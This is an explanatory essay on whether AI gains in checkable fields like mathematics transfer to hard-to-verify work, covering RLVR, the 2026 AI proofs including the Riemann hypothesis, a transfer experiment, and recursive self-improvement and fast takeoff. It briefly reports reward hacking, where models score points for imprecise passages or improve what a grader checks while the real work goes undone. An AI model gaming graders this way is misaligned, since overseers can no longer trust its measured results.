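# Whether AI gains in mathematics extend to fields without checkable answers, and what follows for recursive self-improvement

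## Checkable and uncheckable tasks, and the argument about self-improvement

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved fastest at work that a computer can check, above all mathematics and programming. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. No program can tell whether a research question deserves a year's effort, or whether a historian has interpreted the evidence soundly. Researchers disagree about how far the gains in mathematics will carry over to such work. This disagreement bears on a larger one about whether AI systems will soon build better AI systems on their own, and how fast AI would then advance.

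A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program can reliably mark right or wrong with little effort. A *hard-to-verify task* is one whose result can be assessed only with experts, a long delay or contested judgement. A *verifier* is the program or model that checks the result.

### Training against a verifier

A language model first learns to imitate a vast body of mostly human text by predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning adds a stage of trial and error. As the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) describes it in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the model writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer to a problem, and training makes successful chains more likely and failed ones less likely. When a verifier decides which chains succeeded, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the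 Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name.

The reward rule is short. For a problem x with the reference answer a(x), and a model's response y, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write it in effect as

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) ≡ a(x), and 0 otherwise.

Here ans(y) is the final answer in the response, and ≡ means "is equivalent to", so 1/2 and 0.5 both pass. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences and adjusts the model to make the text of the correct attempts more likely. No one grades the individual steps. A habit such as rechecking a doubtful line becomes more common because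 it tends to precede correct answers.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore identifies the main difficulty of RLVR as exploration, because the model has to come across correct answers often enough to learn from them.

A request for help with a letter of condolence has no reference answer a(x). For such requests, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they prefer. It scores each whole response without an answer key. Training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is needed because a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those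 it learned from. This method covers almost any subject, but it estimates what people prefer, and they sometimes prefer wrong answers. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading open-ended work, gives a human or model grader more specific guidance.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well with the grader without doing what its designers wanted to measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that it can happen even with a verifiable reward, where an exact rule does the grading. For instance, when a model answers questions by searching the web, a program may score the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, and the model can collect points for imprecise passages. The guide rates the gap between the check and the goal as small for exact-match mathematics and large for search behaviour. Overlap and benchmark scores are both *proxy metrics*,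 measurable quantities that stand in for the goal.

### Degrees of verifiability

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. In Toner's chemistry example, a given reaction pathway either yields a given substance or doesn't, but only a laboratory experiment can show which. A poem that must meet a set of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check the constraints immediately. Verifiability depends on how much work the check takes and how reliable it is, and both vary by degrees.

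A numerical answer is the easiest to check. A program can compare it with the answer key in a fraction of a second, but this checks only the final answer, and a model can reason badly and still get the right number. A proof in *Lean*, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, avoids this problem because one invalid step makes the whole proof fail. However, the computer cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind. A proof in ordinary prose needs a competent reader, who may spend an afternoon or several months checking it and still miss a gap.

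Software design is only partly checkable, because a poor design can pass every test today and cause serious problems in two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own model Claude, separates code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on. To show that Claude's code works, Anthropic could cite a year-long fall in how often its staff correct Claude or take over from it. It relied on its engineers' impressions to judge whether the code was easy to understand and build on, and the engineers did not all agree.

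The wait can be far longer for a research direction. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose worth took up to a century to become clear. Smaller choices can be judged sooner. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64 percent. But the human had chosen poorly in all of these cases. In 127 others, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the comparisons. The method also depends on knowing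 how a session ended within hours or days, so it would not work for a research programme that takes a decade.

Historical and ethical judgements are even harder to grade. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) reports that a historian recently used an OpenAI model to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. That question has a correct answer, but unless a signed sheet or a letter turns up, specialists can only argue over style and provenance. Philosophers dispute whether ethical questions have correct answers at all, so more time and money would not settle the grade.

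### Why cheap checking matters so much

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Checking a completed sudoku takes only a glance. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John Cook (2024) gives the example of RSA encryption, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes takes a split second but recovering them from the product is impractical. Students can also check a solution to a differential equation by substituting it back into the equation, however they found it.

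The AI researcher Jason Wei lists several exceptions to this asymmetry in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, though, each later check takes almost no effort.

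Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability depends on five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes the same point in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, saying that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also observes that benchmarks have trouble becoming popular unless they are easy to check, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law explains well why AI solves verifiable tasks, but this evidence doesn't show whether AI will struggle with the others.

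Automatic checking also lets a model train beyond the limits of human graders. With human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as a company can pay people to mark, and fewer people are qualified to mark harder problems. When a program does the marking, the limit is computing power. The program also doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to check the answer. Imitating human text pulls a model towards human performance, and a reward model picks up the blind spots of the people whose preferences it was trained on, but a proof checker will accept a valid proof that no person could have found. Toner cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The rules determined who won each game, so AlphaZero could keep improving past the human level.

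A verifier is also useful after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,024, that chance is about 64 percent. A verifier can pick out the successful attempt, which would otherwise go unrecognised among about a thousand failures.

### Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff

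The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument about self-improvement its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

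Good defines the machine as one that already surpasses people at everything, including judgement, so his argument assumes the point that researchers now dispute. His premises also don't determine how fast improvement would happen. Each generation of machines might bring a smaller improvement than the last, a possibility that forecasters now explore with growth equations.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems developing more capable successors, which in turn develop better ones. Anthropic defines its full form as an AI system designing and developing its successor with complete autonomy, and wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet". People often use the term more loosely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) ties it to AI's growing capacity to write code without supervision, which is a much lower bar. By May 2026 Claude was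 writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, but people still chose most of the goals.

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI research to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts self-improvement but doubts a fast takeoff. Informed people disagree, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

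A common measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Anthropic reports a rise from about four minutes for its best model in March 2024 to 12 hours for a model from two years later. But those were software tasks, which are among the easier kinds of work to check.

### Two routes from mathematics to self-improvement

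In April 2025 Toner argued that the outlook for AI depended on two questions: where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in automatically graded areas will extend to other work. Researchers use the term *transfer* for improvement on kinds of tasks the model did not train on. Toner thought rapid progress would continue only if the answer to at least one question was favorable to developers, and already saw some transfer, for example in models that had learned to notice a mistake and backtrack. Toner guessed that automatic grading would cover only a small share of useful work, but that models would then need only modest, hand-made training sets for much of the rest. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing the two effects. When OpenAI's Deep Research proved good at web research, Toner could not tell whether the company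 had found a way to grade such work at scale or whether skill from mathematics and code had transferred.

One route to self-improvement is transfer, in which training on checkable problems teaches general habits of reasoning that also improve judgement where answers can't be checked. This would include *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and interpreting their results. An AI that combined good research taste with the engineering skill it already has could run AI research from end to end. The doubtful step is from better reasoning to better judgement. Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes, but concedes that today's training methods may never produce it.

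The other route needs no such transfer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research may already be checkable enough. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The result can be verified by timing the code and running the checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. If enough of AI research resembles this task, self-improvement would not require broad ability first. A system with mediocre judgement about history or ethics could still find many improvements, and the successor built from them might be better at history and ethics too.

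This second route also has a doubtful step, because somebody must choose what to measure. In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of a performance gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that verification often limits their training more than raw capability does, and that training can improve whatever the grader checks while the underlying work stays undone.

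If judgement lags, self-improvement by the first route has to wait. The second route can go ahead, but people would still set the direction, which would slow the overall process. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share h of the work keeps its old pace, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/h. If direction-setting makes up 5 percent of AI research, automating everything else would speed up research by at most a factor of 20. That would still be a very large acceleration, and Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never develops good research taste.

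There is now evidence on most of these steps. The mathematical results of 2026 show how far AI gets where answers are easiest to check, and whether it has progressed as quickly in the less checkable parts of mathematics. Yin and colleagues tested transfer directly by training small models on mathematics and testing them on open-ended conversation. Proof graders, rubrics and AI judges bear on Toner's question about where else automatic grading can work, while software and the natural sciences show what happens to progress as checks become slower and more expensive. Patel argues that AI research is checkable enough, which is the premise of the second route. Two tests of research ability, TasteVal and InnovationEval, examine whether AI systems are acquiring the judgement that the first route requires and the second is supposed to make unnecessary. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates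 AI models, has estimated how much AI assistance already speeds up progress at Anthropic. Takeoff models cover the last step, from faster research to an intelligence explosion, and calculate how much slow progress in judgement would delay it.

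## The mathematical results of 2026 and the parts of mathematics that lag

Mathematics makes it possible to test whether AI gains transfer from checkable to uncheckable work within a single field. A computer can check a proof, but no program can check whether a conjecture deserved attention, whether a new definition will prove fruitful, or whether an explanation helps anyone understand. If practice at proving also improved a model's judgement, the improvement should appear here first, because the subject matter is the same. During 2026 AI systems went from settling minor conjectures to proving the most famous one in mathematics, but there is much less evidence about how well they do the rest of a mathematician's work.

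### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

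OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model on open problems, according to a company statement reproduced by Human Progress. People had chosen the problem, and specialists judged the answer by reading it. In comments published by OpenAI, one of those specialists, Noga Alon, called the result an outstanding achievement and its use of algebraic number theory clever.

Ten more results followed in August, in subjects from coding theory to quantum complexity. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports the company's estimate that the text its model generated to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at the company's usual prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into a form that a computer can check.

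The next result cost far more. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. In September OpenAI announced that the motion can break down in a finite time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains that the breakdown requires a smooth external force acting on the fluid, and that the case without a force was still open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing, and its model verified the 166-page solution in Lean. The company's agents needed 88 hours, according to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*

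All parties agree that the agents' solution built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered in recent years. The parties disagree about the role of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were also working on the problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

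### The October release in numbers

These were single successes that companies chose to announce, so they don't show how often the models fail. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative because the company also said how many problems it had tried. It published 722 papers. They fall into 372 groups, one for each problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. The table uses its figures, with approximate counts calculated from its percentages.

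| | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 | – |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 100% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| With a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | 4% |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% |

The model produced something publishable on about 9 percent of the problems and fully solved about 6 percent. All were open research problems, and the solved ones include 90 of the 500 that an AI-generated ranking rates as the most important in mathematics. Humans contributed mostly by choosing the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

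OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to $100 to $1,000. The figure seems to exclude failed attempts. OpenAI posed about eleven problems for every result, so if a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the full cost per result would be about eleven times as high. That would still be a tiny fraction of what Navier–Stokes cost.

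Just over a fifth of the results were counterexamples. The rest were usually arguments about infinitely many cases at once. A program can often search for counterexamples and test them directly, so a list of mostly counterexamples would have suggested that the model's advantage was its capacity for long searches.

More than half of the results had no complete Lean certificate, so mathematicians had to check them by reading. For the results with certificates, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is easy to check for some results. The release included a proof about the zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, and its formal statement takes only nine lines because Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines the function. Proof assistants are least useful where mathematicians are building a theory,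 because a theorem about newly invented objects would need new definitions, and somebody would have to decide whether those captured the intended idea.

Some results also depend on others in the same release. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page paper on the same question for fractions relies on two other new results, so an error in either could invalidate its proof. No one had confirmed either result by 10 October.

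Later in October, AI produced proofs about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, and about local smoothing, a question of how sharply waves can focus.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function equals zero at certain complex numbers, and the positions of these zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero has real part 1/2, apart from some trivial cases. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by roughly x^θ at most. Before October, mathematicians could not prove that the zeros satisfy this condition for any θ below 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof for θ = 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis would give θ = 1/2. For x = 10^16, the bound is about 10^14 with θ = 7/8 and about 10^8 with θ = 1/2.

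The final step took six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to a complete proof on 16 November, according to the timeline that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The October release also contained a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a particularly troublesome kind of hypothetical zero, do not exist. The 7/8 result already implied this, so the second proof attracted less attention, but Alpöge recognised its argument as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in the 1960s to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting.

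Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that vanishes at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots. If it vanishes to order m at each of N points, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m, and a higher order gives a tighter bound. The order of vanishing is normally established by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem, then finding the right setting for the real one. The toy version led Alpöge and Claude to consider replacing the missing derivatives with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry one highly symmetric function to another. Each lift stands in for one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested using √X lifts for primes up to X, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. From there, Alpöge wrote,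 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A person noticed which of several hundred results contained an idea worth pursuing and chose the setting for it. Claude then supplied technical mastery that Alpöge admits to lacking, along with at least one surprising suggestion, the length of the chain. Nobody knows whether Claude would have picked out that result unprompted.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Other mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Kit Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but this one took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirm that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written programs checked the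 proof's validity, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. The programs ran on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect the outcome. One of them took less than 28 minutes (Andrew Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Choosing questions and opening fields

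In August, before the larger results arrived, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even fully automating proof would leave the deepest work undone. Mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until machines took it over. Software such as Mathematica later took over much of the routine manipulation of formulas. Ord expects machines to take over proof too, and he ranks asking good questions and opening new fields above it.

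Good mathematical questions are hard to find because there are so many possible questions. Ord estimates that the mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10^80. A machine that had settled a million statements every second since the Big Bang would have settled fewer than 10^24. Recognising a good question on sight is therefore not enough, because a mathematician has to find the good ones without considering more than a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

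Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. If a proposition takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies one. I don't find this count very informative, because a pointless question of the same length contains as many bits, and the single bit that answered Riemann's question took 167 years to obtain.

Ord's point about training is stronger. Asking questions has no good benchmark, and so no verifiable reward. A model could have learned the skill only from reading mathematics or as a side effect of learning to prove things, and the second would be transfer. Ord finds very little evidence either way, and accepts that AI may master this work too, perhaps very soon.

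There is some reason to expect the side effect, because a long proof needs intermediate statements, and choosing them well is a form of asking good questions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) counts 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the theorems in Alpöge's release depend. Many of these come from Mathlib, but a model that couldn't tell a useful lemma from a useless one would not have finished the rest. However, the theorem being proved provides a test of whether a lemma helped, and someone who opens a new field has no such target.

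Ord's examples show that opening a field can require little technical skill. Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces, of more than three dimensions, and of fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures in the sand, but it took two thousand years for anyone to have them. It can also take a long time to recognize the value of such ideas. For some of the breakthroughs that Patel and Sanderson discussed, it took up to a century, which is too long a delay for a reward in a training run.

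Companies have also barely tested in public whether models can pose good new problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 existing problems, but it did not publish a test in which the model proposed new ones and mathematicians judged them. The lack of evidence therefore partly reflects what the company chose to try.

### Explaining a proof

Explanation is easier to study, because the Riemann proof created an urgent need for it. Alpöge tried to produce an ordinary written version with Claude, and it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the fact that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. A Lean file may have to include this, but no mathematician would write it down for a colleague. Alpöge judged the text unfit to post and released only the code.

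In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof, and that formal validity alone is not enough. They concede that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. On 21 November, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but could not say why. The philosophers' argument identifies this missing explanation but gives no reason to doubt the result.

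Progress since then has been uneven. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. At every stage, a computer could confirm that the shorter version still proved the same statements. Rubinstein had no such check when writing the guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

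A proof's length is only a proxy for its clarity, as the Landau–Siegel result illustrates. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians posted ever simpler proofs of the result in the weeks after the October release. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said it involved no human originality. Terence Tao praised its elegance. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI to get a version down to three pages. He was aiming for more elementary methods, and the shorter proof was a by-product.

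Current models can evidently help produce a good explanation when a capable person keeps asking for one. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another of the new proofs, generally asks a model for the main ideas of an AI paper instead of reading it directly. Kerr then fills in the details alone and returns to the model with questions when stuck. In these cases a person still decided what counted as simpler and when to stop.

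### What this does to a mathematician's working day

The pseudonymous researcher dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI raises productivity across the whole job of doing mathematics by about 50 percent. AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours, but the overall gain is smaller because the job also includes thinking of theorems, writing and reorganising, and AI is still bad at parts of it.

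A 50 percent gain in output means that the same work now takes two thirds of the time. By Amdahl's law, if AI had made some tasks instantaneous and left the others unchanged, those tasks would have filled only a third of the original day. The 50 percent figure is one person's impression of their own output, and it describes an old routine with parts automated. Dynomight suspects that a routine designed around proofs that take little effort would look quite different and go much faster, though a mathematician who insists on understanding the result would still limit the pace.

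Checking takes up some of the time saved. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models need considerable supervision. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the flaw in a promising argument, then reads the argument critically. The models' agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Three models that each miss a given flaw 10 percent of the time would all miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they shared the same blind spot.

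### Limits that fell quickly

Recent history suggests that any limit on what AI can do in mathematics may not last long. Daniel Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that a year earlier they had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 14 November the topologist Michael Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, advised colleagues to leave the loose ends to AI and concentrate on the largest problems, six days before the proof of the largest problem in number theory appeared.

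Forecasters did no better. In July, forecasts on Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement the predicted date was still 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many participants rarely update their predictions, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. When asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude gave 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. This is only an anecdote, but in it a model misjudged the prospects of a field in which it could prove major theorems.

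Aaronson is impatient with people who respond to each achievement by naming a new one that would really impress them. His complaint is fair against anyone who changes the limit after AI has passed it, but Ord set his in August and did not change it, and the later proofs did not pass it. The limits that Litt lists, from arithmetic to Olympiad problems and open conjectures, all involve problems with a correct answer that somebody can check. AI passed those limits quickly, which is good evidence that it will pass the next checkable one too. It is weaker evidence about choosing questions, because training has no comparable signal for that.

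The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws roughly this boundary. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This makes it much harder to argue that AI has only solved famous problems that happened to suit it.

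### Whether any of the results needed new concepts

Among the 2026 results whose ideas mathematicians have described, most combine existing tools in new ways. The unit-distance construction uses tools from algebraic number theory. The Navier–Stokes solution extends an approach that people had already developed. The October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of its originality as "nothing much", while the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong result that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis. Together, these assessments suggest that a result can astonish experts without containing much that is conceptually new.

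Breadth of knowledge probably explains part of this pattern. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), the leading probabilist Hugo Duminil-Copin considers frontier models far better at many mathematical tasks, and cites their encyclopedic knowledge of his field and its neighbours as an example. A system that knows every field can try combinations that no specialist would think of. Mathematicians have won great reputations by combining ideas in this way, but it differs from inventing the concepts that others later combine.

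The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is the best candidate for a concept rather than an ingenious device, though that will depend on whether people can use it elsewhere. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, but expects fellow mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at the length Claude suggested for the chain. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to new ideas in the proof that mathematicians have yet to explain. Mathematicians have simplified the Landau–Siegel proof to three pages of largely classical methods, but nobody has yet done the same for the Riemann proof.

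## An experiment on transfer: training on mathematics, testing on open-ended conversation

The mathematical results of 2026 can't show whether training on mathematics improves a model's other work, because the companies behind them train their models on many subjects at once. A direct test compares two otherwise identical models, one trained only on mathematics and the other on something else. In 2026 Yin and colleagues ran such a test on small models, using everyday conversation as the hard-to-verify task. Training on mathematics made the models much better at conversation, but on one of the two benchmarks the gain was less than half that from training on conversation. Other evidence suggests that part of the gain from mathematics came from learning to answer requests properly at all, which commercial chatbots already do.

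### Separating the prompts from the reward

RLVR usually pairs mathematics problems with a verifier, while reinforcement learning from human feedback pairs chat requests with a reward model. If one method produces a model that is better at conversation, the cause could be the prompts or the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately and kept the rest of the training setup the same.

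Most of the runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Every run uses proximal policy optimisation with the same settings, makes 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, and takes about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The prompts come from three pools. Math contains competition problems. Web contains questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, with reference answers. Chat contains open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and has no reference answers. A program checks the final answers to the Math problems, and a small verifier model checks those to the Web questions. The eight-billion-parameter reward model can score responses to prompts from any pool. Training on Math and Web prompts could therefore use either checked answers or the reward model,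 but training on Chat prompts could use only the reward model.

The researchers tested each model on mathematics, science and programming, and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 prompts and an earlier version of GPT-4 for comparison. The main judge for both was Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

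### How much of the gain carries over

The table gives the main scores in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, AIME is an American mathematics exam, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The AIME score is an average over three years.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
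| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A simple measure of transfer is the gain from training on something else, divided by the gain from training on the task itself. For mathematics training and AlpacaEval, this is

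(29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6 / 56.9 ≈ 0.45.

Mathematics training thus produced about 45 percent of the gain that chat training did. On Arena-Hard, the figure was about 71 percent. Chat training added 7.6 points on MATH500, about 93 percent of the 8.2 points that mathematics training added. On the harder AIME problems, its gain was about 61 percent of that from mathematics training.

The 93 percent figure makes the two models look further apart than they are. The chat-trained model solved 396 of the 500 problems and the mathematics-trained model solved 399, a smaller gap than the ten problems between two runs of a mixed configuration that differed only in their random seed.

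The 45 percent figure depends on how much chat training is used for comparison. Yin and colleagues also trained on 1,000 and 3,000 Chat prompts, with proportionally fewer updates, and reached 34.8 and 46.4 on AlpacaEval. The mathematics-trained model's gain was 84 percent of the gain from the 1,000-prompt run and 61 percent of the gain from the 3,000-prompt run. Scores were still climbing at 5,000 prompts, so a longer chat run would probably lower the share below 45 percent. When the researchers used smaller reward models from the same family, chat training reached only about 54 on AlpacaEval, which raises the share to 52 percent. With a larger starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the shares were 43 percent on AlpacaEval and 59 percent on Arena-Hard.

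### Why conversation gains less

Switching from training on mathematics with a verifier to training on chat with a reward model adds 31.3 points on AlpacaEval. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics problems accounts for only 4.4 of those points, and changing the prompts accounts for the rest. But the reward matters more with broader prompts, such as the Web questions, where the reward model adds 12.7 points.

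This makes sense given what each reward can distinguish. A verifier gives the same reward to a clear solution and a muddled one if both reach the right number. A reward model can score them differently, but solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in the qualities that matter in conversation. Replies to someone planning a trip can differ in relevance, completeness and tone, so the reward model has many more differences to score.

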